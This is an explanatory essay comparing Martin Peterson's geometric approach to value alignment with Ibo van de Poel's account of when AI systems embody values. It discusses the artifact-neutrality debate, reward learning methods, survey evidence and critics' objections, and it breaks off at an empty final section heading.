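# Ibo van de Poel and Martin Peterson on embedding values in AI and the value alignment problem

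## Values in technology and value alignment before 2019

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values. The term comes from computer science, but it relates to an older philosophical question about whether machines, or any other made things, can carry values at all. Two philosophers with ties to the same Dutch research centre wrote on these subjects. Martin Peterson's *The value alignment problem: a geometric approach* (2019) proposed that a machine could represent moral principles as regions in a space of similar cases. Ibo van de Poel's *Embedding values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2020) set out conditions under which an AI system, including the people and rules it depends on, embodies a value.

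### The centre and the two authors

The centre is 4TU.Ethics, a collaboration on the ethics of technology between Delft University of Technology, Eindhoven University of Technology, the University of Twente, and Wageningen University & Research. It runs a graduate school and organises workshops and conferences. In early 2022 the parent federation, 4TU, counted eighty active researchers in the centre's network. Older documents use the name 3TU because Wageningen joined only in 2016 (Sikkema 2016, *Wageningen University in 4TU*).

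Van de Poel is Professor in Ethics and Technology at Delft. His 4TU profile page, *Ibo van de Poel*, describes him as one of the architects of "design for values", a method for turning ethical values into engineering requirements. Peterson came to the subject from decision theory, the study of rational choice. According to his curriculum vitae at Southern Methodist University, he worked at Eindhoven and sat on the ethics centre's management team from 2009 to 2014. He then moved to Texas A&M University, where he was working when the 2019 paper appeared, and has held a chair at Southern Methodist University in Dallas since 2026.

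Van de Poel and Peterson wrote the two papers separately, not as part of a joint programme. Peterson's publication list includes only one work co-written with van de Poel, a five-author discussion of the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek from 2012, and no joint work on AI. Van de Poel's 2020 paper cites a 2011 article that Peterson co-wrote on whether artifacts can be moral agents, but it does not cite Peterson's paper on value alignment.

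### Can an artifact carry a value?

A value here is something that makes a state of affairs good or desirable. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, give autonomy, justice, care and well-being as examples. A norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do. For example, the rule that doctors must not disclose patients' records is a norm that serves the value of privacy.

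In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that a technology's design can settle who gains and who loses before anyone uses it. He rejected the common view that tools are neutral because it leaves out design. On that view, a hammer can build a house or crush a skull, so praise and blame belong to whoever swings it. Philosophers of technology still argue over the essay.

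Winner's best-known example is the roughly two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who built the region's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s, wanted them low to keep twelve-foot buses off his parkways. White car owners could drive to the public park at Jones Beach, but poor people and Black people, who mostly relied on public transit, had a much harder time getting there. Historians have since disputed this story, as Boaz Miller acknowledges in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, which defends Winner's side.

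In other cases in the essay, a designer or buyer had a purpose beyond the machine's ordinary function. In the mid-1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the older process, at higher cost, and the company gave them up after three years. By then McCormick had used them to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, as he had intended.

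Nobody seems to have had such a purpose for California's mechanical tomato harvester. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated thirty-two thousand jobs. Winner found no plot behind these changes, but he still described the harvester as an embodiment of a social order. In 2014, van de Poel and Peter Kroes tied an artifact's values to what its designers meant to achieve. On that view, the moulding machines can count as an example, but the harvester needs a different explanation.

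The fullest defence of neutrality came from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, in a 2014 chapter named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller reconstructs the argument as two premises, that an artifact carries values in more than a trivial sense only if someone can identify them from the artifact itself, and that nobody can do this. Pitt imagines a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses and asks the reader to point to the value in it. The reader could point to the figure for the clearance, but that is just one figure among many, like the depth of the roadbed. Pitt also asks whose values an object is supposed to hold. A university president may see prestige in the football stadium, while a player sees a step towards a professional career.

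Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. Only people endorse things, so on this definition values could hardly be anywhere but in people. Miller objects that this risks deciding the dispute by definition, and proposes a test that investigators could apply to real objects. Miller argues that when a function is value-laden, an artifact embodies that value if it needs certain physical features to perform the function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. Miller has in mind objects such as city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down.

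Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but finds the arguments for it unconvincing. Heyndels' own reply starts from Pitt's drawing. A purely physical description of a bridge leaves out its values, but it also leaves out its function, and no one can describe an artifact as an artifact without referring to functions and intentions. Investigators can still find out what things are for, as biologists do with organs. If they can identify functions by research, they can identify the values that belong to those functions the same way.

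This is a better answer than citing more benches, though it probably will not persuade a determined defender of neutrality. Pitt could say that a historian who studies the overpasses learns what Moses wanted, which is a fact about Moses. The two sides would then agree about the bridges, the buses and Moses, but disagree over whether a design made for a purpose has that purpose as a property of its own. Heyndels does show that Pitt's position is hard to defend. Because Pitt holds that artifacts *cannot* embody values, one possible counterexample is enough to refute him, whether or not the Long Island story is true.

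Peterson has taken a side in this dispute on at least one technology. Southern Methodist University lists a 2026 article of his whose title describes nuclear weapons as "morally neutral means" and assigns humans full responsibility for their use. Winner had called the atom bomb the clearest case of an inherently political artifact, arguing that its destructive power requires a strict chain of command under any government.

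### Russell's statement of the problem

The newer question came from AI research. *AI alignment*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, credits the phrase "value alignment problem" to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Peterson's paper takes its definition from a talk Russell gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2015. On that definition, the problem is how to design autonomous machines whose values "are aligned with those of the human race".

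Russell made the case at more length in an essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists. He argued that AI researchers had become good at building machines that pursue a given goal, but had left the choice of goal to others. A machine can reason without error and still make terrible decisions if its designers give it the wrong goal. Russell illustrated this with a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips invents extraordinary technologies and starts turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

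In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reprints a passage from Russell's 2019 book that explains what "values" means in Russell's question. In ordinary speech, Russell writes, values are what people use to help resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense and recommends speaking of preferences to avoid confusion. He also calls it a misunderstanding to think that the goal is to equip machines with ethics.

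Peterson's paper came out in the same year as that book. In it he reads the question in the moral sense, so strictly speaking he answers a question that Russell says he was not asking. If this is a misreading, it was an easy one to make, because Russell had written in the Edge essay of "the broad system of human values" and predicted that alignment would turn moral philosophy into a key industry. The ambiguity remains. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of influential work in the field, notes that researchers often pursue value alignment without specifying what they mean by human values.

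### Utility functions and reward functions

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can choose the option with the highest expected number. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of the probability of that outcome given the action, multiplied by its utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a household robot must decide whether to make its owner a coffee, and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the owner wants one. A wanted coffee has a utility of 10 and an unwanted one a utility of −2, so making the coffee has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4. Asking first always leads to the right drink but interrupts the owner, and has a utility of 6. The robot therefore makes the coffee. But suppose the owner hates waste, and an unwanted coffee should have counted as −6. Making the coffee then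 has an expected utility of 5.2, and the robot should have asked. This is a very small-scale example of misalignment, because the robot's probabilities and arithmetic were right but one number in its utility function was wrong.

A reward function does a similar job for an agent that acts over many steps. It assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. This is the basis of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Gabriel and Ghazavi list the usual parts of such an agent: a policy for choosing actions, a reward signal that defines its goal, a "value function" that estimates the long-run reward from a given situation, and, in many agents, a model of the environment. The word "value" in "value function" refers to this expected reward and has no moral meaning.

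### Learning the numbers from people

People cannot assign a number to every outcome that matters to them, so researchers have looked for ways to let machines infer the numbers.

One of these is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function, while the inverse method infers the reward function from behaviour. The machine observes what a person does in various situations, assumes that the person is acting to obtain reward, and searches for a reward function under which those actions earn more than the alternatives. Russell's example in the Edge essay is a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about when coffee is desirable. The robot learns what counts as a good result for the owner, without coming to want coffee for itself.

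The method's weakness is that behaviour is poor evidence of what people want. The owner may drink coffee for the taste, for the caffeine or out of habit, and what the robot should do when the coffee runs out depends on which it is. Even a reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it ranks no action above another. Russell also conceded that humans are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". If the owner drinks a fourth cup every afternoon and regrets it every night, a robot that relies on behaviour will keep serving it.

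Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgements instead of observations of how they live. In the same kitchen, the robot would make two cups in different ways and the owner would say which was better. From many such comparisons, a second program, called a reward model, learns to give each cup a score that predicts the owner's choices. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. The robot then adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores from the reward model. Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of written answers.

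The owner no longer has to demonstrate anything, but the robot learns only what the owner approves of at the moment of judging. If the owner always picks the sweeter cup, the robot will make sweet coffee, even if the owner's doctor advises against it.

IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, lists training on human feedback among the methods that aim to satisfy human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same aim. With both methods, programmers no longer write the numbers by hand, but the machine still ends up with a function that turns everything people care about into a score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* identifies the underlying assumption that a utility or reward function can represent human preferences, and argues against basing alignment on preferences.

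### Two different questions

Peterson's paper belongs to this second debate. He asks how a machine can represent moral principles, and his answer is meant to spare engineers from having to give the machine a utility function in advance. He can ask this without assuming that artifacts carry values. Pitt could accept that a machine sorts cases by moral principle and still hold that the principles belong to the people who chose them.

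Van de Poel's paper grows out of the debate about values in technology. Expert bodies in Europe and elsewhere had published lists of values that AI systems ought to respect, such as fairness and human autonomy, and he wanted to know how to tell whether a given system respects them. He therefore asks when a system as a whole can be said to embody a value. If Pitt is right that artifacts cannot embody values, much of van de Poel's account is mistaken.

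Answering one question does not answer the other. A hospital might buy a program with an excellent representation of fairness for ranking patients on a waiting list, and then let senior doctors move their friends to the top. The hospital's system would be unfair despite the program. Another hospital might use a program that has no representation of fairness and sorts patients by date of referral, and still get fair results because the staff designed good rules around it and followed them.

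## Peterson's geometric proposal and its first tests, 2017 to 2020

Peterson first worked out his method for people to use. His book *The Ethics of Technology: A Geometric Analysis of Five Moral Principles* (2017) is about how engineers, officials and others should judge new and existing technologies. In the 2019 paper he recommended the same method for autonomous systems.

In *Moralens geometri* ("The geometry of morality"), a short Swedish account of the book's method, Peterson (2017) explains why he wanted a new method for applied ethics. Applied ethics is concerned with which actions people have the strongest moral reasons to believe right in a concrete situation, given limited and sometimes unreliable information. Peterson argues that nobody knows for certain which general theory of right action is true, so nobody knows whether to follow the decision procedure a utilitarian might derive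 from utilitarianism or one derived from another theory.

He therefore borrowed from two traditions that do without a general theory. One is casuistry, or reasoning from case to case, which is based on Aristotle's rule to treat like cases alike. Anyone who thinks killing is wrong in one case and right in another should be able to name the morally relevant difference. The other is the approach of the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who use a handful of "mid-level" principles, such as autonomy and justice, and weigh them against one another in each case. Peterson complained that it is hard to say what "weighing" means here, and proposed measuring distances instead.

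### From similar cases to regions

The geometry comes from the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who models concepts as regions in a conceptual space, where distance represents dissimilarity. Light blue lies close to ice blue and far from mahogany red. A child who knows no definition of "bird" can classify a penguin as one because it is more like a crow and other typical birds than like a typical fish. Gärdenfors did not apply the theory to ethics. In Peterson's version, each point is a case, a situation in which someone faces a moral choice, and the distance between two points represents how morally different the cases are.

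Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, a review of the book by a philosopher at Delft, reproduces the four steps of the method:

1. Find paradigm cases, in which there is little or no doubt about what ought to be done and why.
2. For each paradigm case, find the principle that best explains the verdict.
3. Compare all cases, including the doubtful ones, for moral similarity.
4. Draw a Voronoi tessellation with the paradigm cases as seeds. Each cell holds the cases nearest to one seed, and that seed's principle governs them.

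Peterson uses five principles. Each states a condition that an option must meet to be morally right:

- **Cost-benefit:** no alternative has a larger surplus of benefits over costs, counting everyone affected.
- **Precaution:** someone takes reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- **Sustainability:** the option does not seriously deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term.
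- **Autonomy:** the people affected do not lose independence, self-governance or freedom.
- **Fairness:** the option does not lead to unfair inequalities among them.

To obtain distances, Peterson asked 583 students at Texas A&M University to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from ten short case descriptions, with 30 to 52 students rating each pair. The average ratings ranged from 0.9 for the most similar pair to 4.8 for the least similar, where 0 meant full similarity. He then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places the cases on a map so that the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. Peterson compares this to drawing a flat map of ten distant cities from distances measured along the earth's curved surface, which makes some distortion unavoidable.

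Researchers can choose the seeds in two ways. One is to pick them in advance, as Peterson suggests for the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after an engineer had warned of a possible leak. Almost 90 per cent of the students applied the precautionary principle to the Challenger case. But Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, notes that only 41 per cent of the professional philosophers in Peterson's study applied the sustainability principle to a climate change case that Peterson counted as a paradigm for it. Peterson suggested that many of them were Americans, and that Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea finds it hard to believe that professional philosophers share this scepticism.

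The researcher can also put the seed at the average position of ordinary cases that people feel confident about. Peterson drew one map of the students' answers this way. All but two cases lay in the region of the principle that most students had chosen for them. This is weaker support than it looks, because each seed was at the centre of the cases to which most students had applied its principle, so those cases were likely to lie near it.

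A principle can also have several paradigm cases, and regions may then overlap. Peterson holds that actions in the overlap are both right and wrong to some degree. In a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2017) objects that a clash of principles does not show that every option is partly wrong. Fossil-fuel companies may appeal to costs and benefits while climate scientists appeal to fairness and precaution, but it does not follow that halting climate change would be "somewhat wrong".

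### The moderate value alignment thesis

In the 2019 paper, Peterson tied the method to what he called the moderate value alignment thesis. Alice Helliwell, a philosopher of art who defends the thesis, explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Alice Helliwell* that AI should align with some human values, but not with all human values or preferences all the time. One reason is that people are often bad judges of what is good for them. Most people would like a lot of money, for example, but an AI system that tried to get it for them might do a great deal of harm.

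Helliwell (2024) argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that art is another area where full alignment would be a mistake. In the podcast, Helliwell and the hosts discuss van Gogh, whose paintings people came to value only later. A system that always gave people what they already liked would leave little room for artists like him. This argument supports the thesis that AI should share only some human values, but it doesn't support the geometric approach, because an engineer could accept the thesis and still train the AI with a reward function.

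Peterson thinks that engineers can pursue moderate alignment without deciding which ethical theory is true or writing a utility function in advance. Part of his argument is that ordinary utility functions, which use real numbers, cannot represent a theory on which some options are infinitely better than others. They also cannot represent a theory that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, because if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then A's must be larger than C's.

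Peterson's practical point is that a machine can apply the geometric method without anyone first assigning utilities to outcomes. He leaves open whether some utility function could mimic the method, and says the answer does not matter. For yes-or-no verdicts, such a function seems easy to construct by assigning 1 to every option the method permits and 0 to every option it forbids. But nobody could assign those numbers before applying the method, so they would not help an engineer build the machine.

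The method still requires numbers in some cases. Where the cost-benefit principle applies, the machine must compare how far each option's benefits exceed its costs, so someone has to decide how much each benefit and cost counts. This is much the same work as writing a utility function, though for fewer cases.

### Similar in what respect?

An invented example shows how the method reaches a result and where critics think it goes wrong. Suppose a city must decide whether to allow driverless buses. On a map of moral cases, the first dimension shows how uncertain the risks are, and the second shows how unevenly the harms and benefits fall. The seeds are cost-benefit at (1, 1), precaution at (5, 4) and fairness at (2, 6). The bus case lies at (3.5, 1.5), because engineers know only some of the risks but most residents would share them. The distance between two points is

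d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

The middle column below gives the distance from the bus case to each seed. The last column gives the distance when differences in the second dimension count half as much.

| Seed | Equal weights | Second dimension halved |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Precaution | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| Fairness | 4.74 | 2.70 |

With equal weights, the cost-benefit principle applies, and the city should ask whether any alternative offers a larger surplus. Someone who gives uneven shares half as much weight would apply the precautionary principle to the same buses and ask whether the safety measures are reasonable. Reducing that weight by only one fifth is enough to change which principle applies.

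Peterson did not tell his respondents which dimensions to use or how to weight them. Shrader-Frechette argues that it makes no sense to ask people how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person may be thinking of catastrophic consequences and another of fairness. They would then use the same words for different concepts, and an average of their answers would mean little. Lokhorst makes the same objection and lists 120 virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that a respondent could have in mind.

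In the book, Peterson doubts that people can make accurate comparisons along dimensions chosen by a researcher. He prefers to collect overall judgements of similarity and interpret the dimensions of the map afterwards. Shrader-Frechette replies that if people cannot judge similarity in a named respect, there is little reason to trust their judgements when no respect is named. In a response published in 2018, Peterson said that his critics were unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling, which is a widely used technique. This is a fair defence of the technique, but the critics also asked whether respondents share a notion of moral similarity at all, which only data could help answer.

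Lokhorst also asked why there should be five principles, and why these five. Peterson had called them necessary and jointly sufficient for analysing ethical issues about technology, but Lokhorst found no proof. Any four or six principles would divide the space just as neatly. Lokhorst asked why Peterson left out maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and why he did not use a statistical method such as factor analysis to find which principles matter. To Lokhorst, the five looked like a list of topics then in fashion in engineering ethics. Peterson does allow the list to change if new cases turn up that the five principles cannot plausibly handle.

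### The 2020 survey

In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) returned to the dispute about similarity with a survey of 475 students on a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M. They excluded students who failed attention checks, did not understand the instructions or admitted to too little effort, which left 392. The students read ten cases, two for each principle, and rated the moral similarity of all 45 possible pairs on a seven-point scale. They also chose which of the five principles, if any, should apply to each case. The 173 students in Survey A chose principles first, while the 219 in Survey B rated similarity first, before seeing the principles.

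The two surveys produced similar maps. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together and the five pairs were distinct. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were not clearly separated, which Verheyen and Peterson concede could be a reason to prefer four principles. They also checked whether the maps fitted the ratings better than chance. The three-dimensional maps had an error score of .088 in both surveys, just under the cutoff of .092 they had calculated from random data. Maps of ratings shuffled among the pairs rarely fitted as well.

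For every case, the most popular principle was the intended one, though the size of the majority varied a good deal:

| Case | Intended principle | Chose it, A / B (%) | Most common other answer, A / B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety improvements | Cost-benefit | 58 / 68 | Precaution, 27 / 22 |
| Cost of CO₂ emissions | Cost-benefit | 46 / 55 | Sustainability, 33 / 27 |
| Challenger launch | Precaution | 86 / 82 | None of the five, 6 / 11 |
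| Possible carcinogen in a solvent | Precaution | 86 / 79 | Sustainability, 6 / 7 |
| Florida water project | Sustainability | 75 / 76 | Cost-benefit, 13 / 10 |
| Biofuels | Sustainability | 73 / 76 | Cost-benefit, 15 / 14 |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83 / 81 | Fairness, 10 / 11 |
| Texas law against local fracking bans | Autonomy | 69 / 78 | Sustainability, 12 (A); fairness, 10 (B) |
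| Rural broadband | Fairness | 65 / 66 | Cost-benefit, 19 / 14 |
| SpaceX launchpad near a village | Fairness | 62 / 59 | Autonomy, 17 / 23 |

Only 9 per cent of the students sorted all ten cases as intended. The similarity ratings varied even more. The average correlation between two students' ratings was .29 in Survey A and .23 in Survey B, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Yet the group average had a reliability of .99 in both surveys.

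These figures fit together. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* people's ratings when the average correlation between two people is *r*:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *k* = 173 and *r* = .29, the result is about .99. A large group can have a very stable average even when its members agree only weakly, because their individual differences cancel out. Another large group of similar students would therefore probably produce nearly the same averages, but a typical student may not see the cases as the average does.

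The result does count against the strongest version of the objection. If each student had judged by a standard unrelated to anyone else's, the average correlation would have been close to zero and the maps would not have matched. Verheyen and Peterson also estimated how much weight each student gave each dimension of the shared map. A different weight stretches or shrinks a dimension, much as the second dimension shrank in the bus example. No weight came close to zero, so the shared map had some bearing on everyone's ratings. But people can weight the same dimensions differently, and the bus example shows that a modest difference may be enough to put a case under another principle.

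Shrader-Frechette's complaint about the earlier case descriptions also applies to the 2020 survey. The book's greenhouse gas case mentioned only matters related to sustainability, so most respondents unsurprisingly chose that principle. In the 2020 survey's fracking case, property owners felt a loss of "independence, self-governance and freedom", which is almost the wording of the autonomy principle. Students in Survey B had not yet seen the principles when they rated similarity, but they had read that sentence. Verheyen and Peterson varied the subjects and settings within each pair of cases and told students to ignore accidental resemblances, but some of the clustering may still come from how the descriptions were written.

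Verheyen and Peterson also repeated the analysis with one case per principle instead of two, in all 32 possible combinations for each survey. Most of these versions failed the shuffling test, a more important result for anyone who wants to use the map on new cases. Five cases give only ten distances, which makes any pattern hard to detect, but Verheyen and Peterson themselves conclude that the structure is "mostly local" and comes mainly from the closeness of the two cases in each pair. The maps also represented short distances better than long ones.

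A doubtful new case may lie far from every seed, and the method then depends on the distances that the maps represent least accurately. The survey included no such case, because all ten were chosen as clear examples of a principle.

### From a region to a decision

Verheyen and Peterson accept that no description of what people think can show what anyone ought to do, and they do not claim that the students were right. To get from the map to advice, they assume that people's similarity judgements are reasonably accurate on average. High reliability cannot support that assumption, because a large group can share a mistake. Even without the assumption, the map can reveal inconsistency, for example when someone judges two cases to be alike but applies different principles to them.

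Even the right principle does not always settle what to do. All five principles say that an option is right *only if* it meets some condition, so they can rule an option out but cannot by themselves show that it is right. Applying several of them also takes further moral judgement. A machine that places the driverless buses under precaution still has to work out which measures are "reasonable", and one that places them under fairness has to know which inequalities are "unfair". Shrader-Frechette calls these weasel words. Shea similarly argues that, in the book as a whole, the geometry was supposed to remove the need to weigh competing considerations, but this need returns in disputes about which paradigm case is closest and what a principle's terms mean.

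The machine also needs the distances between cases. Verheyen and Peterson got stable maps by averaging the answers of many people, but with random samples of 20 students, between 30 and 50 per cent of the maps failed at least one statistical test. A self-driving car cannot collect answers from a few hundred people whenever it meets a new situation. In the book, Peterson suggests that computers might eventually make the comparisons. Engineers would then need a program that judges moral similarity well, and the students' ratings would only be evidence of how people judge it.

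## Van de Poel's account of when an AI system embodies a value, 2020

Van de Poel started from two official lists of values, both published in 2019. The European Union's expert group on AI named respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The IEEE, an engineers' association, included well-being, transparency and accountability in its list. Checking an AI system against such a list first requires knowing what it means for a system to embody a value, and most of van de Poel's paper is about that.

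### Intended, embodied and realized values

Van de Poel uses the term "intended values" for the values designers had in mind for a system. These are not enough to show which values the system embodies, because designers can mean well and still build something that fails to embody the values they intended.

The inspector could also look at realized values, the ones a system brings about in operation. But these become known only once people are using the system, and they may reveal little about the system itself. In Van de Poel's example, a self-driving car causes a fatal accident. One accident may not be enough to call the car unsafe, especially if the circumstances were exceptional or someone was using the car irregularly.

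He traces both difficulties to what philosophers call the wrong kind of reasons problem. If a thing is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, for example by admiring, protecting or using it. But not every such reason shows that the thing is valuable. Someone who has promised to give a friend an umbrella tomorrow has a reason to guard it tonight, but the reason comes from the promise, not the umbrella. Similarly, good intentions are a reason to think well of the designers, and a bad outcome may be a reason to blame a careless user.

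Van de Poel therefore settles on embodied values. A system embodies a value if its designers intended it to serve that value and it does so when people use it properly.

The distinction also helps show what needs fixing. If a system embodies the intended value but the results are poor, people may only need to use it differently. If it does not embody the intended value, the designers have to redesign it. If it has unforeseen harmful effects, they may have to revise the intended values, for example by adding freedom from bias when a system unexpectedly discriminates. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers on AI ethics, reports a significant gap between the intended, embodied and realized values of AI systems. Explanations of a system's decisions, for instance, can lead people to trust it without good reason.

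### The definition and its conditions

Van de Poel took his definition from *Can technology embody values?* (2014), a chapter he wrote with his Delft colleague Peter Kroes for Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. An artifact embodies a value V if:

1. its designers designed it for V;
2. it is conducive to V, which means that using it properly, in suitable circumstances, helps to achieve V; and
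3. it is conducive to V *because* they designed it for V.

A sea dike meets all three conditions for safety. Engineers design dikes to protect people from floods, and the dikes do so because of that design. A bread knife can kill, but its designers made it to cut bread, so it does not embody killing. The designers of a bad pacemaker wanted to improve patients' well-being, but the pacemaker does not do that, so it does not embody well-being.

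The third condition rules out coincidences. Suppose a carmaker fits a warning buzzer for safety, and the buzzer never works. The car is still safer than most because it has a weak engine, which the carmaker chose to save money. The carmaker designed the car for safety and the car is safe, but not because of anything the carmaker did for safety.

Van de Poel and Kroes also explain how an artifact can embody a value that it does not always realize. A speed bump embodies traffic safety because of its designed features. If someone put one on a racing track to test the drivers' skill, the same features would not make anyone safer. In their chapter in Kroes and Verbeek, they call safety here a "final" value, because it matters for its own sake, and an "extrinsic" one, because the bump has it partly through its relation to its designers. An embodied value need not be part of the artifact's function.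 They accept Winner's story about the Long Island overpasses for the sake of argument, and conclude that the overpasses embody racism even though their function is to carry one road over another.

The 2014 chapter and the 2020 paper use the definition for different purposes. In 2014 van de Poel and Kroes wanted to refute the claim that artifacts cannot embody moral values, so a few clear examples were enough. In a footnote they call their conditions sufficient and leave open whether they are necessary. In 2020 van de Poel treats them as necessary. The verdicts on the knife and the pacemaker depend on their being necessary, because if the conditions were only sufficient, an artifact that failed them might still embody the value in some other way. Treating the conditions as necessary creates a problem when a system does harm that nobody intended.

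### Five building blocks

Traditional sociotechnical systems consist of technical artifacts, human agents and institutions, by which van de Poel means the social rules that people follow. AI systems also contain artificial agents and technical norms. Van de Poel asks which of these five components can embody values.

Institutions can embody values, as can technical artifacts such as the dike. Van de Poel analyses institutions with a scheme by Crawford and Ostrom that separates who a rule applies to, whether they may, must or must not act, what the action is, when the rule applies, and what happens if they disobey. For example, drivers in the Netherlands must keep to the right or the police will fine them. Some institutions have no penalty, like the expectation that residents greet their neighbours, and some are only useful habits, like keeping to one side of a busy pavement. An institution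 is conducive to a value if the value would be achieved when everyone followed it. The Dutch traffic rule therefore embodies safety even when some drivers ignore it.

Human agents cannot embody values, because nobody designs them. They have values of their own and can build values into other things. Van de Poel sees people as both a risk and a resource for a system, since a person who can ignore instructions can also improvise when something unexpected happens.

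Artificial agents are computer or robot systems that are autonomous, interactive and adaptive. They can embody values because people design them, but they cannot embed values in anything else because they have no intentions. Unlike dikes, they may adapt to serve a value in new ways when circumstances change. They may also adapt so that they no longer serve the value under normal circumstances, which Van de Poel calls disembodying the value.

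How likely this is depends on the kind of agent. Van de Poel uses a classification from the philosopher James Moor. *Ethical impact agents* affect people in ways that matter morally, but nobody designed them for those effects, so they embody no values. *Implicit ethical agents* embody the values that programmers built into their behaviour, though the agents may lose these values as they adapt. *Explicit ethical agents* can represent moral categories and reason about them. *Full ethical agents* would also have consciousness and free will, and van de Poel doubts that anyone can build one.

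An explicit ethical agent does not necessarily embody the values that it represents. If its designers work top-down and program it with an ethical theory, it will typically embody some values from the start. If they work bottom-up and let it learn values from its surroundings, it embodies none at first, because they have not designed it for any particular value. It may then learn fairness or prejudice. This distinction is not always clear, since engineers who choose an agent's examples so that it will learn fairness have arguably designed it for fairness. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) present their argument as deepening van de Poel's, but they rely more on representation, holding that AI can embody moral values because its computational models can include representations of them.

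Technical norms are encoded rules that govern how artificial agents behave and interact. A norm embodies a value if human designers made it for that value and carrying it out serves the value. Agents can also develop norms among themselves, but by this definition those norms do not embody values, even if they are useful. Designers can write norms that an agent always follows, which is probably impossible with people. Designers may still prefer to allow exceptions because following the law, for example, takes some interpretation.

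### From the parts to the whole

Van de Poel first applies the definition to a system that is designed in its entirety. Such a system embodies a value V if its designers designed it for V and it achieves V when the people and artificial agents in it follow the relevant rules, including the instructions for using its artifacts. Not every part has to embody V, and the people in the system do not have to care about V personally.

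Most AI systems grow out of older ones, so nobody designs them as a whole. Van de Poel relaxes his definition for these systems, saying that such a system embodies a value V if the parts people designed for V make it conducive to V.

An invented example shows the difference. An accounting firm wants to hire trainees fairly, which it takes to mean that equally qualified applicants should have an equal chance of an interview.

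| Building block | In the hiring system | Does it embody fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artifact | An online application form | No. Its designers made it for convenience. |
| Institution | Recruiters must give a written reason for passing over a higher-ranked applicant, or the firm reopens the vacancy. | Yes, if selection is fairer when recruiters follow the rule. |
| Human agents | Recruiters, some of whom favour graduates of their own college | No. They have values but do not embody them. |
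| Artificial agent | A program that its designers built to rank applicants fairly, and that adapts to recruiters' choices | Yes at first, but it may disembody fairness. |
| Technical norm | A coded check that blocks any update that would rank equally qualified test applicants differently because of their college | Yes, if the check works. |

Without the coded check, the program might learn from the recruiters' choices and start ranking graduates of one college higher. It would then no longer embody fairness, even though no engineer had changed it.

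Suppose the firm had commissioned the whole system at once in order to hire fairly. If equally qualified applicants have equal chances when everyone follows the rules and the check runs, the system embodies fairness under the strict definition. The convenient form and the biased recruiters don't change this conclusion.

In a more realistic case, the firm bought the form and the program separately and added the rule and the check after complaints. Nobody designed the whole system for fairness, so it doesn't meet the strict definition. It meets the relaxed one if hiring is fair because of the program, the rule and the check. It meets neither if hiring is fair only because so few people apply that the firm interviews all of them. If the recruiters ignore the rule about written reasons, the system may still embody fairness without making hiring fair.

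Van de Poel's definitions do not specify what fairness is or how much of it a system must achieve. If two inspectors disagree about whether an unpaid internship should count as a qualification, they may also disagree about whether the firm's system embodies fairness, even if they agree on every fact about how it works. The same difficulty arose for Peterson's machine, which had to classify inequalities as fair or unfair.

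### Two lessons for designers

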